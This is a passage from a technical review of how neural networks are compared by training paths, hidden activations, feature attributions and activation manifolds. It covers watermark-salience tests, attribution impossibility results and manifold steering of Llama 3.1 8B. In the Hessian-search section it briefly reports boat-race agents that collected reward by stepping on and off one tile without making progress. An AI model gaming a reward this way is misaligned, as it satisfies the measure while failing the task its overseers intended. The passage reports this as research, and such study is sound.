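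Predictions for test images are more informative, because the networks can end up making different predictions on them. Three coordinates explained 63% of the stress, and networks with different architectures followed more distinct paths. The median test error was about 40% for fully connected networks and 10% for large residual networks. Networks with the same architecture tended to get the same images wrong, and different starting weights hardly changed their paths.

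### How the task can keep the dimension low

A deep network can fit almost any set of labels, so a lack of flexibility can't explain this small number of dimensions. In a follow-up paper, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) use linear models that they can analyse exactly, and trace the small number of dimensions mainly to the task.

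Let $r_t$ be the list of errors on the $n$ training inputs after $t$ steps of gradient descent, and let $K$ be the $n\times n$ matrix with entries $x_i^\top x_j/n$, which measure how similar the inputs are. With a squared-error loss and a step size $\alpha$,

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\alpha K)\,r_t,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r_t=A^t r_0\quad\text{with }A=I-\alpha K.$$

Along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the error by $1-\alpha\lambda$. If $\alpha=1$, ten steps reduce the error to 0.1% of its original size for $\lambda=0.5$, but only to 95% for $\lambda=0.005$. In images, text and sound, a few eigenvalues are large and the rest fall off roughly geometrically. Mao and colleagues call such data "sloppy".

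The starting errors are the starting predictions minus the targets $y$. If the starting weights are random with mean zero, the average of $r_0r_0^\top$ is $yy^\top+\sigma^2K$, where $\sigma^2$ is proportional to the variance of the starting weights. The covariance matrix of all the points on all the training paths, over $T$ steps, is then

$$P=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}A^t\,yy^\top A^t+\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}A^tKA^t-\bar r\,\bar r^\top.$$

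The first sum describes the path a network would follow if it started with all its predictions at zero. The second describes how far random starting weights spread the networks around that path. The last term subtracts the average error $\bar r$ and affects only one direction.

The path in the first sum begins along $y$ and turns gradually as the errors with large eigenvalues disappear. Successive points are so similar that nearly all of the path lies in a few directions, however many training inputs there are. The researchers proved a lower bound on how fast the eigenvalues of this sum fall. If the largest eigenvalue of $K$ is 1,000 times the smallest, the eleventh eigenvalue of the sum is less than 2% of the first. In their experiments, the eigenvalues typically fell about twice as fast as the bound requires.

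The second sum can raise the dimension, especially after long training from large starting weights. The low dimension therefore depends both on the task and on small starting weights, which are an ordinary choice in training. The 2023 experiments also suggest that the starting weights matter. When every network started near the same point, ten dimensions explained 87% of the stress, even on artificial data with no dominant directions.

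The argument for extending the analysis of linear models to deep networks relies on a similarity between their training paths. An embedding computed only from linear models trained on CIFAR-10 preserved the distances in the whole collection almost as well as one computed from all the networks, but it preserved the distances among the nonlinear networks less well.

### The same path with different features

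Linear models also show why a shared path in prediction space is weak evidence of a shared strategy. Suppose the model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is trained on data where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and the target is their common value. Every training step then changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at its initial value.

| Starting weights | Final weights | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) | Shapley values for (1, 1) |
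|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.3) | (0.8, 0.2) | 1 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.2) |
| (−0.3, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.8) | 1 | 0.2 | (0.2, 0.8) |

The Shapley values here use independent removal and an average input of zero. At every step of training, the two models make identical predictions for every input in the data, so they follow the same path in prediction space. Yet one relies mainly on the first feature and the other on the second. If the features were a horse's shape and a copyright tag that always appeared together, only the model that relied mainly on the tag would be a serious concern.

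Gradient descent on a linear model never changes the weights in directions orthogonal to the data, so the random initial values in those directions remain unless a penalty on large weights shrinks them.

### Comparing hidden layers

Hidden activations can distinguish networks that make the same predictions. In *Exploring the Manifold of Neural Networks Using Diffusion Geometry*, Abel, Steindl and colleagues (2024) ran the same 100 test images through each network and measured how similar each pair of images was in a hidden layer. They turned these similarities into the step probabilities of a random walk between images, which gave one 100 by 100 matrix per network. They measured the distance between two networks as the square root of the summed squared differences between their matrices. This works for layers of different widths because each matrix describes the images, not the neurons. They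 then placed the networks in two dimensions using PHATE, a method related to diffusion maps that compares the logarithms of step probabilities.

Among 200 fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, the ten most accurate clustered together on the map. Their average distance from one another was 8% of the average for networks in general.

Some of this clustering is expected, because a network has to separate the classes to classify well. The distance between classes in the hidden layer accounted for 74 to 89% of the variation in accuracy. The networks within each group also had the same starting weights and differed only in learning rate, momentum and weight decay, so the experiment doesn't show whether networks with different random starting weights would cluster as tightly.

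### One algorithm for modular addition, or two

Modular addition is a better test of whether networks learn the same algorithm, because researchers can write down the candidate algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks with ordinary attention learn the Clock algorithm and networks with uniform attention learn the Pizza algorithm. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that both kinds of network learn the Pizza algorithm.

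To add $a$ and $b$ modulo 59, the network places each number on a circle, at the angle $\theta_a=2\pi fa/59$ for some whole number $f$. The Clock adds the two angles, so its result is on the circle at $\theta_a+\theta_b$, while the Pizza adds the two points, so its result can be anywhere in a disc.

Earlier work had found that the input to a typical first-layer neuron is close to

$$\cos(\theta_a+\varphi)+\cos(\theta_b+\psi),$$

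where $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are constants that the neuron learns. If $\varphi=\psi$, this equals

$$(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)\cos\varphi-(\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)\sin\varphi.$$

The expressions in brackets are the two coordinates of the Pizza's point. If every neuron has matching constants, the group of neurons depends only on these two numbers, and its activations form a disc. If the constants don't match, the group depends on four numbers, the sine and cosine of each angle, and its activations form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neurons of this form cannot produce the Clock's circle.

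The researchers downloaded the original Clock and Pizza networks and applied PCA to the inputs of their first-layer neurons. In both, two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the same disc. The constants nearly always matched across hundreds of newly trained networks, with either kind of attention. In a network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, the points formed a torus instead of a disc.

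This is good evidence that the two kinds of attention do not lead to two algorithms. The paper's larger claim is that all these networks, including the one with the torus, use a single class of manifolds, because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc. But the projection loses information, so whether the networks are "the same" depends on how much detail matters. When $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are nearly opposite, the Pizza's point is close to the centre of the disc, where the answer is hard to read, and the network has to rely on neurons with other values of $f$. The torus does not have this problem, so distinguishing the two could help predict a network's errors.

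### Paths through the weights

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics*, looked for low-dimensional structure in how the weights of small transformers changed during training. The transformers had to find marked numbers in a sequence of 32 tokens and add them modulo 8 or 16. Xu saved the weights every 100 steps and applied PCA to the snapshots of each attention matrix, which has 16,384 weights. Three or four components typically captured 90% of the variance.

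Needing only a few components is weak evidence of structure by itself. A long random walk in a space with very many dimensions needs only about six to explain 90% of its variance, because successive positions are close together. The collapse also disappeared when Xu added the feed-forward layers that transformers normally have between their attention layers.

The few directions differed between runs with different starting weights. Xu suggests that the runs found rotated versions of equivalent solutions, but we would also expect the directions to differ if the runs had learned different mechanisms. Mao and colleagues found that weights from different starts do not share a low-dimensional linear subspace, even though the predictions do. Weights are a poor basis for comparison because reordering the neurons in a layer changes the list of weights but not what the network does.

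### Different mechanisms close to one network

Separately trained networks show which solutions training tends to find, but there may be others that it rarely reaches. In *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) searched for these other solutions by changing a trained network's weights while holding its outputs nearly fixed.

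The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, measures how sharply the outputs change when the weights move in each direction. In a trained network, many directions are almost flat. The method takes a small step along flat directions, corrects any drift in the outputs with ordinary training steps, and recomputes the flat directions when necessary. It can also steer towards networks whose hidden activations differ as much as possible from the original's.

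The first test used small recurrent networks that had to remember three bits. The original networks stored the eight possible memories as eight stable states. An unsteered search led to a network whose hidden state kept drifting within one of eight separate regions while the output stayed constant.

The second test used a vision transformer with 22 million weights. Changing the size of the weights by only 1.3% lowered its accuracy on ImageNet by less than one percentage point. But the hidden activations of seven other trained models, and even of an untrained transformer, resembled the original's more closely than the changed model's did.

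Some of the alternatives also behaved differently. One agent had learned to find the source of a smell by surging into the plume and sweeping from side to side whenever it lost the scent. The search found a version that followed the edge of the plume and did at least as well. A boat-race game rewarded agents for entering certain tiles, to encourage laps of the track. Three of the ten searches ended with agents that stepped on and off a single tile, collecting the reward without making progress.

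These results show that networks can perform a task well with very different mechanisms, but not that ordinary training often produces such differences. In the memory task, ten separately trained networks had hidden activations close to the original's, and only the steered searches found networks that differed much more. Huang and colleagues conclude that the similarity between trained networks may come from a bias in training rather than from the requirements of the task. They matched the outputs only approximately and on a limited set of inputs (512 images for the transformer), so some of the alternative networks may behave differently on other inputs.

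### Equal functions with different insides

In linear networks, the outputs can match exactly. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed networks with two layers of weights, which compute $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x=W_2W_1x,$$

so replacing the first layer by $QW_1$ and the second by $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden activations but never the output. The freedom is so great that the researchers could arrange the hidden activations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant. They did something similar with a nonlinear digit classifier while keeping all its predicted classes on the training set.

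Resistance to noise in the weights was enough to make networks converge on similar activations, but good performance on new data and resistance to noise in the inputs were not. Suppose a network with one hidden neuron computes $w_2w_1x$, and the product of the weights has to be 1. If each weight has a small random error with variance $s^2$, the output for $x=1$ has a variance of about $(w_1^2+w_2^2)s^2$. That is $2s^2$ for weights of 1 and 1, but about $100s^2$ for 10 and 0.1. Avoiding large weights and activations removes most of the freedom to choose between weights that compute the same function, and the remaining arrangement of activations reflects the task.

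Networks related by $Q$ differ internally but share all their strategies, where a strategy is a recurring use of input features. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) required attribution methods to satisfy implementation invariance, which means that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs must get equal attributions. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy this requirement, so they can't distinguish Braun and colleagues' networks. They can distinguish the two linear models with weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), because those models' outputs agree only on inputs that occur in the data.

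### Comparing networks by their attributions

We can compare feature use directly by computing attribution vectors for the same inputs in every network. One possible distance between two networks is the cosine distance between their vectors for the same input, averaged over all inputs. The two linear models are 0.53 apart by this measure and 0 apart in prediction space. We could embed a matrix of these distances with the same kind of method used for the predictions, which would give a map with one point per network. We must use the same attribution method, baseline and explained output for every network, or the map would partly show differences in how we computed the attributions.

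Apicella and colleagues made this kind of comparison within their pools of 100 networks, changing one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, or dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. On the three tabular datasets, the most important features generally differed most between networks with different starting weights. On the two image datasets, the source of randomness made less difference. Starting weights can therefore substantially affect which features a network uses, even though they hardly affected the paths in prediction space.

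In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) came closer to mapping networks by the features they use. They compared image classifiers of similar size and accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they computed a heatmap of the pixels that mattered to one network. They then showed a second network a blurred copy and gradually restored the original pixels, starting with those the heatmap ranked highest. If the second network's confidence rose quickly, the regions that mattered to the first network also mattered to the second. They plotted these scores using a version of PCA that works from similarities.

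Networks of the same type lay close together, with separate groups for older convolutional networks, newer ones, transformers, and ConvNeXt, a convolutional design that borrows ideas from transformers. Heatmaps from older convolutional networks worked well for every type, but heatmaps from ConvNeXt worked much less well for the older networks. The older networks probably use fewer features, most of which the newer ones use too. *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures* (2023) similarly reports that one architecture could usually recognise images that kept only the features selected by another's attributions, with a slight loss of accuracy.

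Jiang and colleagues also studied how the networks combined image regions, which a single heatmap can't show. They divided each photograph into 49 patches and searched for the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's confidence. They then removed patches from these sets and counted the subsets that still kept at least half of the network's confidence.

| Network | Sets found per image | Patches per set | Subsets keeping half the confidence |
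|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, older training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| Swin-T, a transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| ConvNeXt-T-3 | 9.3 | 6.6 | 3,089 |
| ConvNeXt-T-3 with batch normalisation | 9.3 | 6.5 | 673 |

The newer ResNet50 can recognise an object from any of several small subsets of patches, much like an OR rule, but quickly loses confidence when a subset is incomplete. The transformer adds up evidence from more patches and loses confidence gradually. Much of this difference comes from normalisation, which rescales activations inside a network, as the last two rows show. Batch normalisation rescales each channel separately, and switching to it removed nearly 80% of the subsets without reducing accuracy on ImageNet.

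These comparisons use partly blurred photographs, which are unlike the training data, so the scores also depend on how well each network handles missing regions. In one example, a transformer trained to imitate a convolutional network scored higher than Swin-T on the regions that Swin-T's heatmap had selected. Its high score shows that those regions were enough for a confident prediction, but not that it relied on them when given the whole photograph.

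## Testing whether the map describes the network or the data

The shape of a strategy map depends on both the network and the inputs, and either can produce a group. In the two-feature example with a linear model, all four clusters came from gaps in the data. Clark and colleagues tested whether groups can arise this way in photographs with watermarks, the kind of cue that made attribution maps well known.

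### Cats, dogs and a watermark

The researchers took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection. In the class-linked version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent logo near the top. In the balanced version, half of each animal's pictures had the logo, and in the third version none did. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five splits of the data and five sets of starting weights.

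The table shows how often the networks ranked a random dog above a random cat, in per cent (AUROC × 100).

| Watermarks in training | Tested with class-linked marks | Tested with balanced marks | Tested without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the first row had clearly learned to use the watermark, because they lost 13 points when it no longer indicated the class. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three tests. If attributions show what a network has learned, they should assign the watermark much more importance in the first row than in the second.

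To check this, Clark and colleagues made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without. They divided the average absolute score of a watermark pixel by the average absolute score of all pixels, so a ratio of 1 means that the watermark area got no special attention. These are the ratios for pictures with the watermark, averaged over cats and dogs:

| Method | Class-linked training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
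|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-$\epsilon$ | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-$\alpha\beta$ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

(Deconvolution is an older method that passes only positive signals backwards. Gradient SHAP approximates Shapley values from gradients, and LRP-$\alpha\beta$ weights positive and negative contributions separately.)

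For the same area in pictures without the watermark, the ratios were between 1.0 and 1.2. Whether a picture had the watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the training watermarks were class-linked or balanced explained only 2 to 3%, although the difference was in the expected direction. The networks trained without the watermark gave it the highest ratios. An edge filter, which highlights sharp changes in brightness and uses no network, gave a ratio of 1.7.

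Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mainly reflect salience, meaning how much a structure stands out in the picture. This would affect any map made from the attributions. For one network of each kind, the researchers computed the first singular vector of the attributions for 1,440 watermarked pictures, which is the same as the first PCA direction. The watermark was visible in this vector for all three kinds of network and all five methods. Someone looking at the first axis of a PCA plot could therefore find a "watermark strategy" in a network that had no chance to learn one. A map of marked and unmarked pictures would probably also split into two groups for every network, because the ratios for the two sets were so different.

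### Sensitive to the mark without having learned it

The networks trained without watermarks may be a weaker counterexample than they seem. In the last row of the first table, their AUROC fell from 89.8 to 87.1 with balanced marks and to 84.7 with class-linked ones. The three figures would be about equal if the mark had no effect on the networks' outputs. The drop was larger when most of the marks were on dogs, which suggests that the mark tended to push the output towards "cat".

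High scores on the watermark could therefore be accurate, because the networks responded to the unfamiliar shape even though they had not learned to associate it with a class. An auditor would want to know about this sensitivity, but calling it a learned shortcut would be wrong.

The result for the balanced networks is harder to explain, because the watermark hardly changed their accuracy but still had a ratio of about 1.7. This may be because the ratio uses absolute values. Two watermark pixels with scores of +3 and −3 cancel in the output but count as 6 in the ratio. A network that had learned to subtract the watermark from the picture might have many such pairs. Summing the signed scores over the watermark would show whether the watermark favoured one class overall, as it should consistently do in the class-linked networks.

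The choice of baseline may also have affected the results. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures contained the same information, and the new networks were about as accurate. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-$\epsilon$, the watermark area now scored lower in marked pictures than in unmarked ones. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for the networks that had seen watermarks in training.

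This is roughly what we would expect from a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by $x_i-\tilde{x}_i$. A bright watermark pixel with a value of 0.8 in the usual encoding has 0.2 in the inverted one, so its score shrinks to a quarter if the gradient keeps its size. With the average picture as the baseline, both factors would change sign and the score would stay the same. Baselines can't be the whole explanation, because the ratios for LRP-$\alpha\beta$ and Deconvolution still rose when the watermark was present.

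A second experiment used 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of whole pictures. In the class-linked version, half of the animal pictures were darkened and half of the vehicle pictures were lightened. With four of the five methods, lighter test pictures got higher scores for lightness regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth method, Deconvolution, does not multiply by the pixel values, and it responded to the change only in networks trained with lightness linked to class. An attribution method should behave this way, but Deconvolution did not do so with the watermarks.

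The study used a similar small convolutional architecture throughout and left the attribution methods on their default settings. It measured importance within heatmaps and did not cluster them. Its results are strong evidence against inferring a learned shortcut from a highlighted watermark alone, but they don't undermine the horse-tag result, which also relied on adding the tag to pictures and removing it. No published reply seems to have tested these objections yet.

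### Features that help without predicting anything

A network can also use a feature that is not associated with the right answer. Such a feature, called a suppressor, helps the network remove noise from another feature. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) gives the example of a background that shows how bright the lighting was.

Suppose a tissue sample has brightness $x_1=y+s$, where $y$ is 1 for diseased tissue and −1 for healthy tissue, and $s$ is the lighting. The background has brightness $x_2=s$. The lighting is independent of the disease, so the background alone cannot be used to predict the diagnosis. But $x_1-x_2=y$, so the best model uses both. For a sample with $x_1=4$ and $x_2=3$, the output is 1, and the Shapley values with a baseline of zero are $(4,-3)$.

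Conditional removal doesn't solve the problem. If the lighting varies widely, neither the brightness $x_1$ nor the lighting predicts the disease well alone, but together they determine it, so each gets a score of about 0.5. Both the disease and the lighting affect $x_1$, so once we know $x_1$, the lighting becomes informative about the disease. For example, a brightness of 4 could mean diseased tissue under lighting of 3 or healthy tissue under lighting of 5. This effect is known as collider bias, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) uses it to define suppressors.

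The score of −3 correctly describes the function, because a brighter background would lower the output. But on a map, samples with unusual lighting could form a group with large scores for the background, which would look like a Clever Hans strategy. Forcing the network to ignore the background would then make it much less accurate.

Attributions cannot distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut, but the training labels can help. For the cat and dog images, counting the watermarks in each class is enough. The count gives 80% for one class and 20% for the other in one version of the data, and 50% for each in another. Clark and colleagues cite earlier work that combines a trained model with such tests of single features.

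Suppression was probably not the main reason for the high watermark scores. If it were, the balanced networks would have had higher ratios than the networks that had never seen the mark, but their ratios were lower.

### What a single score cannot settle

A positive attribution from Shapley values or Integrated Gradients does not reliably show that increasing the feature would increase the output, though people often interpret it that way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for a family of methods that share two properties. The methods' scores add up to the output minus the average baseline output, and when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

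With a single feature and a baseline of 0, the first property forces the score to be $f(x)-f(0)$. Three models that all output 0 at the baseline can then have the same score at $x=1$:

| Model | Score at $x=1$ | Effect of a slightly larger $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily with slope 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises to 1 at $x=0.5$, then stays flat | 1 | None |
| Rises to 1.2 at $x=0.8$, then falls with slope −1 | 1 | Output falls |

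The theorem generalises this by showing that for any behaviour near an input and any score, some model has both. So no test based only on the score can beat guessing in the worst case. If a test detects a model's sensitivity to a feature at least 90% of the time, it must also wrongly flag some insensitive models at least 90% of the time. The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the models are flexible enough to combine any local behaviour with simple linear pieces elsewhere, as neural networks usually are.

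Training might rarely produce such awkward models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They checked whether attributions could predict which way to move a feature and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The image tests are weaker evidence about whole regions, such as a watermark, because they used single pixels, which people seldom interpret one at a time.

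The theorems still allow attributions to work well for linear models and gradients to reliably answer questions about small enough changes. For larger changes, one can run the network many times. In one of the paper's examples, the goal is to test whether changing a ten-pixel watermark by up to 5% alters the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 evaluations detect an effect that large over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

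A map also contains more information than a single score. At $x=0.9$, the three models in the table have scores of 0.9, 1 and 1.1, so comparing scores at neighbouring inputs tells the models apart. But the score of a one-feature model is its output shifted by a constant, so comparing the outputs directly would tell them apart equally well.

### Repeating the map with something replaced

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the large number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how heatmaps and several other kinds of explanation can also look plausible for neural networks with random weights. The paper recommends running every analysis on random networks too.

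Testing whether a strategy map describes the network or the data means repeating the whole procedure with one part replaced and comparing the new groups with the original ones, for example with the adjusted Rand index.

| Replacement | What it means if the same groups appear |
|---|---|
| Raw inputs instead of attributions | Gaps in the data may explain the groups |
| An edge filter instead of attributions | Visible outlines may explain them |
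| Random weights instead of trained ones | The architecture and inputs may be enough to produce them |
| A network retrained on data where the cue is unrelated to the class | The groups don't depend on having learned that relation |
| A network retrained from new starting weights | The groups are reproducible, but could still come from the data |

The fourth comparison exposed the problem with watermarks. It takes the most work, because someone has to know the cue and add or remove it in the training data. Easier variants include randomising one block of layers, which can show where in the network a pattern arises, and using a snapshot from early in training, which can show when it arises.

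A map that looks the same after a replacement can still be right. The class-linked networks did use the watermark, which an edge filter also highlights. But the similarity makes the map poor evidence for the strategy, so other evidence is needed.

Another quick check is to explain a different output for the same input. If the heatmaps for "cat" and "dog" are identical, they can't show what separates the two decisions. Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, turn this into a measurement. They put the attributions for all of a network's outputs into the columns of a matrix, scale each column to add up to 1, and compute the singular values. Take two features and two outputs:

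$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix gives both outputs the same explanation and has singular values of 1 and 0, while the second gives them different explanations and has singular values of 1 and 1. When the singular values fall quickly, the explanations for different outputs are nearly the same. A very large first value is also bad because it allows noisy scores much larger than the output they explain. This analysis covers one input at a time, so it can test the attribution method before anyone builds a map.

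Some comparisons favor attributions. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, studied networks that identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. LRP ranked the known marker genes for each type far higher than a ranking by raw gene activity did, so its scores were not just copies of the inputs.

Their second experiment shows how much the result depends on the comparison. They simulated cells with 128 genes, in which every regulatory link between genes was known, and trained a network to predict the effects of altering one gene. They then imagined an analyst who knew the regulatory links only for the six genes that responded most strongly to each alteration. LRP recovered these links better in the trained network than in untrained ones, and better than expected from choosing targets at random.

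The researchers then compared the scores with randomly rewired sets of links in which each gene kept its numbers of incoming and outgoing links. The real links did not match the scores significantly better than the rewired ones, although the easier comparisons had suggested a discovery. The scores had picked out genes that responded strongly, but had not distinguished direct targets from the others.

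### Predicting a change before making it

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that researchers relied too heavily on intuitions from individual examples and should treat these intuitions as hypotheses that an experiment could refute. For a cluster, this means writing down the expected effect on the output before changing the feature.

If the network seems to rely on a watermark to classify the pictures in a cluster, removing the watermark from new pictures that fall into the cluster should lower the class score. Changing a similar number of pixels elsewhere should have a smaller effect, and adding the watermark to pictures outside the cluster should raise the score. Averaging these changes in score over many pictures measures how much the network relies on the watermark.

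This test would probably separate the three kinds of network that classified cats and dogs. Adding the watermark should push the class-linked networks towards "dog", have little average effect on the balanced ones, and push many of those that had never seen it towards "cat". Only the training data can show whether an effect reflects a learned association, but its direction and size would be more informative than a highlighted logo.

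A network can use the tag even if the prediction fails, because under an OR rule either the tag or the horse's shape is enough. To check for this, one has to remove the tag from pictures in which the horse's shape is also hidden.

### Steering a model along a curve

Researchers can also test a proposed activation manifold directly by replacing hidden activations while the network runs. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, an older open language model, in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They asked it questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about months, letters and people's ages.

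For each possible answer, they averaged the activations at layer 28 over all questions with that answer. They reduced the averages to 64 principal components and fitted a smooth curve through the resulting points. They fitted a second curve to the model's average output probabilities. The curves for weekdays and months were closed loops, and those for letters and ages were open.

The researchers then compared this activation curve with straight lines through activation space in three ways. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the curve and the second is for straight lines.

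| Task | Correlation with distances along the output curve | Departure from natural outputs | Match with the path found in reverse ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

The first comparison involves no intervention. It shows that answers far apart along the activation curve are also far apart along the output curve.

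For the second, the researchers replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points between two answers. They used the Bhattacharyya distance to measure how far the outputs strayed from the output curve. Along the activation curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along a straight line, probability jumped between days that were not neighbours. On average, the outputs strayed 2.8 times as far along the straight line as along the activation curve.

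In the third comparison, the researchers worked in reverse, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting path of activations was closer to the activation curve than to a straight line in all four tasks, though the match for ages was only moderate.

The results also held for a surface. When the model read words generated by a random walk on a 5 by 5 grid, its activations formed a curved sheet. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet changed the predicted row and left the column almost unchanged, and moving along the other did the opposite.

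This is causal evidence that positions along the curve control the answer, but straight lines are a weak comparison. The curve passes through averages of activations that the model produces on real questions, so we would expect points on it to give natural outputs. A harder test would compare the curve with other curved paths between the same answers. Layer 28 is also near the end of the 32-layer model, where activations and outputs should resemble each other anyway. The $R^2$ in the reverse test measures only the directions in which the activation curve extends, so it could miss departures in other directions.

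Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a network to predict video frames of a car in a valley, and report a correlation of 0.99. This is weak evidence, because they calculated the "output" probabilities for the car's position from distances between activations. The predicted frames are better evidence. In them, the car moved smoothly when the activations followed the curve, but blurred and then jumped when the activations followed a straight line.

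The researchers acknowledge that their tasks were simple. The model's answers were the days or letters themselves, each answer was a single token, and the correct order was known in advance and used to fit the curve. It is unclear whether the method would work for something like flattery, which has no obvious order and affects whole passages of text.

Mackey and colleagues showed with their manipulated J-lens that models with the same ordinary behaviour can differ away from the activation manifold, so they could respond differently to the same straight path. Strange outputs along that path show that it left the range of activations the model normally produces, but not that the model uses the curve to answer ordinary questions.

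Mackey and colleagues tested geometry more directly in a small network with two tasks, adding numbers modulo 53 and reproducing a short list of numbers. The network represented the first task with circles around the origin and the second with straight rays from it. The vector from the origin to a point on a circle is perpendicular to the circle, while the vector to a point on a ray lies along the ray. Keeping only the part of each activation tangent to its circle or ray should therefore stop the network from adding but still let it reproduce the list. The experiment confirmed this, and keeping only the perpendicular part had the opposite effect. The researchers caution that the two tasks separated so cleanly partly because the circles were nearly perfect.

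An attribution map does not allow the same intervention, because a network never uses its attribution vectors to compute anything. The closest equivalent is to change the inputs. If a map of horse photographs shows a band that runs from "tag" to "shape", one could take new photographs and fade the tag in steps. According to the map, the photographs' attribution vectors should move along the band, and the attributions to the tag roughly predict how much the class score will fall.
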